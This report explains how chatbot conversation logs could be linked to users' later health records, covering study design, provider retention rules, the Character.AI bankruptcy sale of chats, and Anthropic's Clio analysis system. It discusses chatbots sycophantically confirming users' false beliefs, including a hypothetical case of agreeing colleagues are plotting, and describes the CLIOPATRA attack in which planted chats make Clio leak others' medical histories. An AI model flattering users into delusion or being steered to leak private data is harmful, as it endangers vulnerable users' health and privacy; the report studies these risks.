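# Linking chatbot conversation logs to users' later health: who holds the data and how independent researchers could use it

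## What it takes to connect a conversation to a later health outcome

Connecting a conversation to a later health outcome means joining a person's chatbot logs with records of what happened to their health afterwards. Providers, the companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI, store the conversations. Hospitals, death registries and the users themselves hold the health information. Medical researchers routinely join records in this way, which they call record linkage. Almost nobody has done it with chatbot conversations, although many people now turn to chatbots for personal support. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults do so.

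The purpose of linking chatbot conversations to later health is to find out whether people whose chatbot flatters them or confirms their false beliefs are worse off some months later than similar people whose chatbot does neither. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interest. News stories about people who became delusional during marathon chats can't settle the question, because they start with people who fell ill and leave out flattered users who stayed well.

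### Why ratings of replies cannot settle it

A simpler method would skip the health records and have experts mark harmful chatbot replies. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. After a 90-minute calibration session, three psychiatrists independently rated 360 replies to made-up users in distress on eight five-point scales, including severity of potential harm, empathy and clarity about the chatbot's limits. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from the raters or error. Values below 0.40 count as poor, and the eight scales scored between 0.087 and 0.295. Raters disagreed most about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, where reliable safety ratings matter most, and least about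 ADHD.

This disagreement comes largely from different standards rather than carelessness. On the scale for clarity about limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 because almost none of them told users outright that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply suggested seeing a professional. Both standards are defensible, but averaging the scores gives a number that matches neither psychiatrist's judgment.

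Other panels have agreed more closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians and an AI judge rated conversations about suicide risk with the same rubric, and their agreement was about 0.8. Even there, when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) had 27 clinicians rate simulated chats and found a correlation of only 0.41 between two people rating the same item. A tighter rubric probably helps, but even if every psychiatrist gave every reply the same mark, that mark would still be a forecast of how the reply affects the user. One rater in the study by Jafari and colleagues remarked that "there's no blood test for a good response", and another pointed out that telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive now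 and delay treatment for years.

Reading more of the transcript helps only to a limited extent. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), several of whom are clinicians, argue that nobody can reliably infer a user's mental state from a chat transcript. Two users can type much the same words while in very different mental states, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least.

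Users' opinions of a chatbot are no substitute for data on their later health either, and may be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Chats with substantial potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions received higher ratings than the average chat. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Automated tests do not measure later health either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calculates a potential-harm score for chatbots advising distressed teenagers, but explicitly warns that the score does not estimate observed clinical outcomes.

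### The five parts of a linked study

Nadia, a hypothetical user, is 29 and works in an insurance office. In March she starts asking a chatbot how to handle a manager who dislikes her. By May she believes that several colleagues are working together to push her out. She now uses the chatbot until two or three in the morning and sleeps four hours a night. The chatbot mostly agrees with her. In September she spends two weeks on a psychiatric ward. To use her case in a study, researchers need a dated log, a measured exposure, a later outcome, an identifier that joins the log to the outcome, and a comparison group.

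The conversation log is the stored record of Nadia's messages and the chatbot's replies, and it loses most of its value without timestamps and model versions. Timestamps show the order of events. If the chatbot was already agreeing in April and the belief took hold in May, the agreement may have fed the belief. If Nadia arrived with the belief fully formed, the chatbot was agreeing with something she already believed. Versions matter because providers replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so she may have talked to two rather different chatbots without noticing. In feedback data from Claude users, Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorting chats became more common after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released two new models. They could not say what caused the rise, because it was gradual and the mix of people leaving feedback may also have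 changed. The log also has to cover multiple sessions. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, puts the ability to follow one anonymised user over many sessions high on its list of what researchers lack.

The study next needs an exposure, which is epidemiologists' term for the feature whose effect a study examines. Heavy chatbot use is one possible exposure, but it doesn't tell a provider what to change. The share of replies that agreed uncritically would be more useful, but someone has to calculate it from the text of the conversations. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Its raters could easily distinguish highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones, with a very large gap of 2.32 standard deviations, but the experimenters had built those chatbots to differ, and ordinary products presumably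 differ less.

Researchers also differ in what they count. Ibrahim and colleagues count active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning, while others look for agreement with factual errors or for taking the user's side in a quarrel. Under a loose definition, Nadia's chatbot could score similarly for saying "that sounds exhausting" and "yes, they are plotting against you", though only the second would worry her psychiatrist.

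A health outcome is something that researchers or clinicians measure about a person's health after the conversations, such as a symptom score, a diagnosis, an admission or a death. Nadia's log doesn't contain one. Her messages stop two days before she enters the ward, but they would also have stopped if she had recovered, switched to a rival chatbot or died. Sharma and colleagues had the same problem even with 1.5 million conversations, because they could detect actual harm only when a user mentioned it in the same conversation. Most of the users who had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it still held it, so they had no regret to mention.

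The timing of an outcome measurement can also make it hard to interpret. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) came closer than most to a linked study in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*. They collected 187,093 conversations from 766 volunteers, had an AI model rate a subset for sycophancy, and joined the ratings to the volunteers' scores on the PHQ-8, an eight-question measure of depressive symptoms. But the PHQ-8 covers only the previous two weeks, and the study uses one score per person, while the histories have a median of 13 active months. A high score might reflect an effect of the conversations or depression that was already present when they began.

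Researchers then have to match the chat log to the health record. The hospital files Nadia under her name, date of birth and patient number, while the chatbot provider has an email address and perhaps a phone number. Without a shared identifier, researchers can compare only averages, such as chatbot use and psychiatric admissions by region, and cannot follow Nadia individually. Organisations that share sensitive records tend to de-identify them first, which removes the names and other direct identifiers needed to link them. Even then, a colleague who read about the manager and the insurance office could probably guess who she was. Sehgal and colleagues avoided the matching problem by obtaining both the log and the questionnaire from each volunteer.

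Even if a team has all of that for Nadia, it cannot tell whether she would have fallen ill anyway. For that it needs to compare her with people much like her, with similar trouble at work and similarly bad nights, whose chatbot pushed back. Otherwise the result may reflect confounding, where a third factor influences both the chatbot use and the outcome. Sleeplessness, for example, could easily both keep Nadia up typing and make her ill.

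In the ChatGPT histories, for example, uncritical agreement from ChatGPT averaged 1.58 for people with moderate or worse depressive symptoms and 1.42 for the others before adjustment. Once Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for topic, model family, date and the users' characteristics, the difference was no longer distinguishable from chance. This is probably because people with more symptoms bring up personal distress more often, and ChatGPT responds to such conversations in a more validating style whoever the user is.

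Random assignment deals with confounding better. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. People in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. The gap is small, and it is in a self-reported feeling rather than a clinical outcome such as hospital admission. But pre-existing insomnia is unlikely to explain it, because random assignment spreads people with insomnia across the groups.

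A comparison also depends on who stays in the study. Selection bias is error caused by differences between the people in a study and those outside it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later; 439 answered. The analysis includes a Heckman correction, which models who returns and adjusts the estimates to match. But the correction relies on assumptions about the 743 who did not return. Nadia would very probably be one of them, since a woman on a psychiatric ward is unlikely to be filling in surveys.

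### Symptom, trigger or worsening

Even when researchers can link conversations to later health outcomes, the direction of causation can remain unclear. In a 2026 article from the University of California, San Francisco, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist and computational-health scientist there, describes three possible relations between heavy chatbot use and psychosis.

Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of an illness rather than its cause. One of Sarma's patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, but the showers don't cause the mania. If the same was true of Nadia's nighttime chatbot use, it was an early sign of an illness that had already begun, and a blunter chatbot would have made no difference.

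Alternatively, chatbot use may trigger psychosis in someone who would not otherwise have developed it, as lack of sleep or certain drugs can. If so, a chatbot that questioned her story about the colleagues might have kept her out of hospital.

Or chatbot use may make an illness that would have developed anyway start sooner or become more severe. In that case, Nadia would still have needed treatment without the chatbot, but perhaps not until the following year, and perhaps as an outpatient.

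In practice, there is no sharp line between triggering an illness and worsening one. In Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, the head of psychiatry at the University of Michigan says that psychosis often starts after a triggering event in a person with an underlying vulnerability. The woman in the UCSF case report by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) had no history of psychosis, but she had lost sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants. More than one of these relations can also hold in the same case. Nadia's first sleepless week might lead her to the chatbot, and the chatbot's agreement might then make the illness worse.

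The distinction affects what people can do with a finding. If heavy night-time use is purely a symptom, making chatbots less agreeable will not prevent admissions, but a sudden change in someone's use could still be a warning sign. Sarma hopes that a planned UCSF–Stanford study will find such signs in patients' logs. A log can therefore predict a crisis well without showing what caused it, and a headline that chatbot use "predicts" psychosis could be true under any of the three relations.

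### Benefit, and the routes to data

Chatbots may help some users. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) summarises a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which users of a generative AI chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. Chatbot use may also have no effect. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) describes a chatbot that was tested on anxiety and depression around childbirth and did not help. A linked study must be able to detect improvement, harm or no effect. Admissions and deaths are poor measures of improvement because most users have neither to begin with, whereas a symptom score taken before and after chatbot use can show change in either direction. The sample matters just as much, because a study confined to psychiatric patients will miss anyone whom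 a chatbot helped enough to stay away from the clinic.

Researchers can get the data in several ways. Providers can analyse their own logs, and volunteers can share their conversations and answer questionnaires. Clinicians' notes sometimes mention a patient's chatbot use, and PsyPost, a psychology news site, has covered research linking ChatGPT use to worsened psychiatric symptoms. Morrin and colleagues want consenting patients to donate transcripts, which researchers would match to admissions, medication changes and self-harm in health records to estimate how common and how large the harms are. Lawsuits can also make conversations public. According to the Center for Humane Technology, a consultant to the family's lawyers, ChatGPT's conversations with Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, became partly public because his family looked for them and sued.

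| Route | Dated log | Measured exposure | Later outcome | Joining identifier | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company analysis | Yes | Yes | Only what users mention in the chat | Account details, but no health records to join | Yes, other users |
| Consented cohort | Yes, if users export it | Yes | Yes, if researchers return to them | Yes, by consent | Yes, among volunteers |
| Clinical records | No, only clinicians' remarks | Crude | Yes | Patient's side only | Other patients only |
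| Matched records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawsuits | In part | For one person | Yes, often a death | Yes | No |

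## Who holds the conversations and who holds the health records

Nadia's case would leave records in at least four places. The chatbot provider stores her conversations, and the hospital has the notes from her two weeks on the ward. If she lives in the United States, her health insurer has the bill, and her phone may have recorded how little she slept. To link her conversations to her health records, researchers need the provider to still have the conversations when they request them, and to have kept them attached to an account that can be traced to her. A provider's deletion rules can prevent a study by removing either the conversations or their link to the account.

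### What the providers keep

OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The exceptions are chats that OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons and chats it had already de-identified and separated from the account.

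Copies of conversations that aren't attached to an account can't be linked to health records. If a patient comes home from the hospital, feels embarrassed and deletes all her conversations, researchers who find her through the hospital two months later won't be able to get her log. People who regret their conversations are presumably more likely to delete them, so a study that collects logs after an admission would tend to lose some of the cases it most needs.

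A court can require a company to keep conversations that users have deleted. In 2025, the court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to do this, as the company explained to its customers in *Response to NYT data demands*. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI kept the chats as possible evidence in the copyright case, and health researchers had no claim on them.

Under the consumer terms Anthropic announced in August 2025, it keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them and for up to 30 days if the user refuses. If its safety classifiers, the models that detect violations of its usage policy, flag a chat, its 2025 rules also let it keep the chat for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A researcher with a seven-year-old score could therefore learn that a user's chat was flagged, but the chat itself might already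 have been deleted.

Under its 2025 rules for the Gemini chatbot, Google deleted a user's activity after 18 months unless the user chose another period. Google could keep chats read by human reviewers for up to three years, but it disconnected them from the user's account first. So someone who fell ill two years after the relevant conversations might have nothing left to share.

Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, and providers keep them only briefly. Under 2025 rules, Google keeps them for 72 hours and OpenAI for about 30 days. A person who uses temporary chats for their most private subjects would look to researchers like a light user with few worries.

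Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, has kept more conversation data than most chatbot companies. Its users talk with the same character for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

In 2025, the privacy policies of OpenAI and Anthropic allowed each company to use conversations for its own research. Sharma and colleagues could therefore study Claude conversations on a scale that no university can match. Neither policy gave outside researchers any right to do the same.

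### Exports and paid panels

Researchers can get conversation logs from users instead of providers, as Sehgal and colleagues did with the volunteers in their study. ChatGPT and Character.AI both let people download their histories.

An export is a copy of what is in the account on the day the user requests it. It omits deleted and temporary chats, and it is unlikely to include the provider's private assessments of the user, such as a safety classifier's score. It also omits conversations on other companies' products. If someone used ChatGPT for work and a Character.AI companion at night, their ChatGPT export would show only the work conversations.

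Some companies pay people for these histories. Measure Protocol, which sells data about consumer behaviour, recruits Americans who agree to share their ChatGPT or Gemini conversations for research. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used Measure Protocol's data from July to October 2025, which covered 2,626 users and more than 1.1 million prompts, or about 420 per user. The records include the chatbot's replies and timestamps. The team split long sessions by topic and trained a model to sort the pieces. This produced about 41,500 conversations on health from 1,558 people, about 59% of the panel.

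The study looks for signs that a reply was hard to understand, such as a user asking the same thing again. It doesn't measure anyone's health. The team labelled the diseases mentioned in the text but deliberately did not infer diagnoses. That seems right, since someone who asks about diabetes may have it, fear it or be asking for a parent. The researchers received de-identified conversations and did not try to identify the users, so they couldn't have looked up a medical record.

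Measure Protocol itself is better placed to collect health data. It pays its panel members, so it presumably can contact them, and it could send them a depression questionnaire every few months or ask permission to link their medical records. This would produce something like the ChatGPT histories study, with over three times as many people and repeated measurements. The weakness would be in who signs up, since someone who believes that her colleagues are plotting against her seems unlikely to sell her private conversations to a data company.

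### Hospitals, insurers and registries

A hospital's electronic health record, the clinical file it keeps on a patient, has the most detail about an illness. Nadia's would include her diagnosis, her medication and what she told the staff, perhaps with a line about the chatbot. But it covers only her care from one hospital or group of hospitals. If she had gone to an emergency department in another city in July, her own hospital's record might not show it.

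Insurers have records from more providers, but in less detail. An American insurer receives a claim from each clinic, hospital and pharmacy that bills it, so it could put the July visit and the September admission in order. Each claim includes a date and a diagnosis code, but a researcher could learn little from these about how ill she was. Insurers also lose track of people who change jobs and move to another plan, which makes it harder to follow patients for several years.

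National registries avoid much of this. Denmark gives every resident a personal number and uses it in its registers of hospital contacts, prescriptions and deaths. Danish researchers can therefore follow nearly the whole population for decades, including people who would never volunteer for a study about chatbots. The United States has no equivalent for hospital care, but the National Center for Health Statistics compiles state death records into the National Death Index. Approved researchers can search it for the people in their studies. If a user stops sending messages, a search could show whether that person died or just stopped using the chatbot.

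None of these holders has a record of people who never seek care. If Nadia had got better at home, only she could have told researchers, by answering questions about her symptoms or sharing the sleep data on her phone.

### Both halves inside ChatGPT

OpenAI now has a product that brings conversations and health records together. *Health in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets eligible users in the United States, on free and paid plans, connect ChatGPT to Apple Health, Android's Health Connect, hospital systems' patient portals, the clinic chain One Medical and the testing company Function Health. The medical records can include lab results, visit summaries and clinical history, according to an earlier OpenAI help page, *What is ChatGPT Health*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* identifies b.well as the company that supplies the connection to American healthcare providers.

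OpenAI says that over 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to City AM's *Big Tech wants to access your health records*. Only some of them live in the United States, and presumably far fewer will connect a medical record.

If Nadia had connected her phone and her hospital records in March, OpenAI would have had the time of every message, her sleep data from Apple Health and, after September, possibly a summary of her hospital admission. New records sync as they arrive, so nobody would have had to contact her again to learn what happened. Her records would also be easy to match to her conversations, because she would have signed in to both accounts herself. OpenAI would have four of the five parts of a linked study for a user like her, and could look for the fifth, a comparison group, among other people who had connected their records.

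The data would still be hard to interpret. ChatGPT uses the connected records to shape its replies, so a user's health can change the replies whose effects researchers want to study. If a diagnosis of depression syncs in June and ChatGPT is gentler with the user from then on, a careless analyst would find that gentle replies go with depression and might conclude that they caused it. Users can also edit the list of current conditions and medications that ChatGPT keeps for them, for example by marking an illness as over, but this doesn't change the hospital's file. Researchers would want the synced record and its date rather than the edited list.

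OpenAI has loosened the separation between health conversations and the rest of ChatGPT since it launched ChatGPT Health. JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* reported at the time that OpenAI would keep health data apart from other chats and would not train its foundation models on conversations in the health tool. Now, with the user's permission, ChatGPT can draw on connected data in any conversation. OpenAI still does not train its foundation models on the synced records or use them to target advertisements. But it can use conversations that refer to those records to improve its models if the user's general setting for model improvement is on. If someone asks ChatGPT to explain a psychiatric discharge summary, OpenAI may train on that conversation unless they have switched the setting off.

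When someone turns off syncing, the health records tend to disappear before the conversations. If a user disconnects a hospital, OpenAI deletes the synced records within 30 days, but anything from them that ChatGPT has already repeated in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation. If a parent turns the feature off for a teenager's linked account, OpenAI deletes the synced data and leaves the chats.

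OpenAI's help page makes no provision for outside researchers. OpenAI's separate *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) governs the connected accounts. A privacy specialist points out in Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* that AI companies typically fall outside HIPAA, the main American health-privacy law. For now, only OpenAI can compare what ChatGPT told these users with what their doctors later recorded.

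Anthropic announced in January 2026 that paying American users could connect health records and Apple Health to Claude. Amazon has owned One Medical since 2023 and launched an AI assistant for its patients in January 2026, so it runs both the clinic and the chatbot. According to Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected*, b.well also supplies Google's health AI work, Samsung and Perplexity Health. If so, b.well might be a more useful partner for researchers than any single chatbot company, since it could provide health outcomes for users of rival chatbots. Each company would still hold its own users' conversations.

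### Character.AI's bankruptcy and the sale of its chats

All these arrangements depend on the provider staying in business. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells what it owns. The company chose to sell its assets, which included the conversations.

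The Character.AI chat archive covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Users had talked to "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, plus a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user.

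Health researchers would find this combination unusually valuable. Character.AI had already marked the users it considered at risk, and comparing those marks with later admissions or deaths would show whether they predicted anything. IP addresses are poor identifiers, because households share them and they change, but a profile with an email address would be a reasonable start for matching users to health records. The archive also includes people who had stopped using Character.AI, whom surveys of current users miss. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reported that, according to a court filing, Character.AI had 12 million monthly active users worldwide. Unless many people had several accounts, at least nine million of the American accounts must have been idle in any given month.

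The same features make the archive dangerous if misused, and state governments reacted within days. In mid-October, forty attorneys general asked the court to protect users in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reported that they wanted any buyer to honour users' opt-outs.

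The Justice Department's bankruptcy office then asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, who would independently advise the court on what the company could sell and on what terms. Smalley reports that the office called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous" because parts of it suggested that the company could sell at least some users' chats. But when users asked, the chatbot replied that it would share nothing without their permission. The court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman.

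Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November, and Character.AI named it lead bidder for the platform the next day. On 16 November the two signed a $10 million contract that required a court order letting the chats move to the buyer without further consent from users. Character.AI made promises in the contract about consent, age checks and minors, but these lapsed on the day the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments of its own for the period afterwards (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

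On 23 November a coalition that had grown to 42 attorneys general objected. They argued that the proposed terms would let the buyer ignore requests to delete data, use the chats however it liked and sell them again. They asked the court to reject both the terms and the bidder, and argued that any sale must exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. In a remark published in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *AI Weekly*, Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the center, described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge".

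The coalition did not stop the auction. Character.AI disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing Smirks and Pangs, and a judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on 24 November (Constantin, 2026, *42 attorneys general fight Character.AI’s plan to auction users’ chats*). The Justice Department's office and the ombudsman had also objected to the bidder, but they withdrew their objections once they knew who was behind it (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

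Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.AI's app and ongoing business. Character.AI valued the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), of which $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million for certain other assets, mainly a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The court had not approved either deal by 5 December. It has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete both sales around the end of the month.

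The new owner will receive adult users' chats along with the platform, so that people can continue with their characters, but will not receive under-18s' accounts or the associated data. This probably only partly meets one of the attorneys general's main demands, because the figure of 2.1 million counts accounts whose holders declared an age under 18, and some teenagers will have claimed to be older. Character.AI also says the buyer is committed to its privacy standards, but the contract of 16 November did not include that promise.

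The announcement does not state what will happen to the minors' chats. If the company destroys them, it will protect many children from having a stranger read their most private conversations. It will also destroy what may be the largest record of what companion chatbots said to teenagers, while families and regulators are asking whether those chatbots harmed the teenagers who used them.

The attorneys general did not ask for the archive to be kept for health research. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, urged the court to pause the sale, but the aim was to find out how Character.AI had built its models and whether it had the right to the data. If anyone has proposed keeping a copy for research, the proposal has had little publicity.

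A research copy would raise some of the same objections as the sale. These users did not agree to take part in a study, and a chatbot had assured many of them that nobody else would see what they wrote. A court could impose conditions that a commercial buyer would resist. For example, it could require that the chats be held in a secure research environment, where approved researchers can analyse records but not take them away, and that only the chats of people who later consent be released. Somebody would have to fund and run this, and the bankruptcy timetable allowed only 50 days between the filing and the auction.

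Character.AI has reminded users that they can export their data through the app or the website. A teenager who does so before the sale closes may later have the only surviving copy.

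## What companies can learn from logs without reading them: Clio and similar systems

A provider can study its users' chats by having a language model read them and looking only at the totals, so employees don't have to read the chats themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all do some version of this, and most published figures on how often people in distress talk to chatbots come from these companies.

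### How Clio handles one conversation

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built for this purpose and now calls Anthropic Insights. Suppose Nadia's chatbot is Claude. At 1:40 one morning in June, she writes that two colleagues, whom she names, stopped talking when she walked into the kitchen. She asks whether they are collecting evidence against her and requests help with an email to human resources. Claude agrees that the pattern looks deliberate and drafts the email.

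Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. Ordinary code can compute some of them, such as the number of messages. For most others, a small, cheap model reads the transcript and answers a question, such as what the user wants overall, in at most two sentences and without names or places. For Nadia, it might write that the user wanted help with an email about colleagues they believed were working against them. The answer would leave out Claude's agreement, because the question was about her request. To capture that, an analyst would have to add a question about how Claude responded.

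An embedding model then converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists, so an algorithm called k-means can sort them into k clusters. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Anthropic keeps k secret because people abusing Claude could use it to work out how much coordinated activity Clio would miss. Nadia's summary would probably be grouped with summaries of other workplace disputes, most of which involve no delusion.

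A larger model reads 50 random summaries from each cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a short title and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. Nadia's cluster might be titled "Help write complaints about workplace conflict". Finally, Claude builds a hierarchy by proposing broader categories, removing duplicates, assigning each cluster to the best-fitting category, and renaming the categories to match their contents. An analyst could click from workplace communication down to Nadia's cluster and see its size, but could not open her chat.

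Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

- The model that summarises conversations leaves out private details.
- Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. It needs both minimums because one prolific user could otherwise fill a cluster alone.
- Anthropic instructs the model that describes clusters to leave out private details too.
- Another model audits the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.

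### What the tests cover

Tamkin and colleagues checked the privacy layers on 5,000 real conversations. A model scored the text at each stage from 1 (identifiable to an individual) to 5 (not identifiable). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and no cluster description scored below 4.

To test Clio's accuracy, the team had Claude write 19,476 chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about subjects such as extremism and dangerous home medical procedures, accuracy fell to 84%, perhaps partly because Claude had been reluctant to write convincing examples. The team estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so expense probably isn't stopping companies from publishing more.

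These accuracy figures are for topics, whereas health researchers need to know how the chatbot behaved and how the user felt. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing the published accuracy for such questions, because the original tests didn't include them. It also warns that Claude tends to assume the worst when describing problems and may, for example, label ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy". Claude will also find a fault in every conversation if the question requires it to name one.

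Clio is also poor at detecting rare events, which include most of the serious harms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 25 of these, and a minimum cluster size of 50 would remove them or merge them into a broader cluster. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially to improve privacy, which would make rare events even harder to detect.

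### Whether the totals can expose someone

Tamkin and colleagues rely on tests rather than a mathematical guarantee of privacy. The standard guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change what a system publishes. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that only one includes Nadia. A system M, which adds some randomness to its results, is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

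P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S),

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. If ε is 0.1, including Nadia can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely. Someone who sees the result therefore learns very little about her.

This guarantee makes simple counts only slightly less accurate. Nadia can change the number of users with signs of psychosis by at most one, so with ε at 0.1, the provider would add random noise of about ten users on average, which hardly matters in a count of 50,000. The guarantee is much harder to provide for written descriptions, because there is no simple limit on how far one unusual chat can change the wording of a paragraph. That is why Tamkin and colleagues didn't attempt it.

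*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents Google's differentially private alternative to Clio. The system clusters conversations with a private method and builds the descriptions from privately selected keywords. In a simple test of leakage, it protected users better than a pipeline modelled on Clio. Google has since applied it to real requests to its image generator, Nano Banana. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) reports that evaluators in the earlier tests preferred some of Urania's summaries to the non-private ones, so privacy need not make descriptions of common subjects worse. But a differentially private system has to suppress a keyword that only three people used, even if a psychiatrist would want to know about those people.

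Some evidence suggests that Clio needs stronger protection. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran on their own machines, where it processed invented medical chats mixed with real public ones. Their attacker plants conversations that lead Clio to reveal details of someone else's chat in a cluster description. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats. When the attack appeared to succeed, the recovered history was almost always correct. Clio's automated audit missed major leaks. In larger collections of chats, the attack worked on fewer targets but remained just as precise.

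Anthropic acknowledged the risk when the team reported it, but considers such an attack impractical against the real system because an attacker wouldn't know when Anthropic was drawing its sample or what question the study would address. The planted chats would also have to be picked from a very large volume of traffic, and a person reviews every description before outsiders see it. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks with the data it was about to publish, and they could not identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that these auditors assumed too weak an attacker, since outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and abusers reportedly already send Claude enormous numbers of conversations.

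Anthropic's argument is fairly convincing for a random sample of all Claude users. It would be weaker for a study of 3,000 patients from one hospital, because more people would know who was in the sample and when. Hospital staff would also already have the ages, genders and symptoms an attacker would need.

### OpenAI's fixed categories and missing users

OpenAI's researchers choose their categories in advance instead of deriving them from clusters of conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. An automated tool removed identifying details, and a model then assigned each message to categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. None of the researchers saw the text of these messages. They checked the classifiers against human judgement on WildChat, a public collection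 of chats whose users had agreed to share them.

Fixed categories work well for measuring how common something is, because researchers can apply the same definition every month. Anthropic also recommends them for this purpose, because its open-ended clustering will produce different clusters if it is run twice on the same data. But researchers can't use a fixed list to find a problem nobody thought to include.

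In OpenAI's sample, 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, a share Chatterji and colleagues call fairly small. Users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so that share would amount to roughly 50 million messages a day. The team also compared users by occupation, using a data clean room and reporting only on groups of at least 100 users.

The sample excludes users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, and anyone who wasn't logged in. Some of these exclusions protect people who have asked for privacy. Together they probably have little effect on a study of how adults use ChatGPT for work, but they would remove many of the people who matter most to a study of harm.

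If Adam Raine had given his real age, sixteen, he would not have been in the sample. By May, Nadia thinks people are gathering evidence against her, and she might well opt out of training or delete her chats. OpenAI may ban someone who makes threats during a manic episode. A family may close a relative's account after a suicide, which would remove both the death and the conversations before it from the study.

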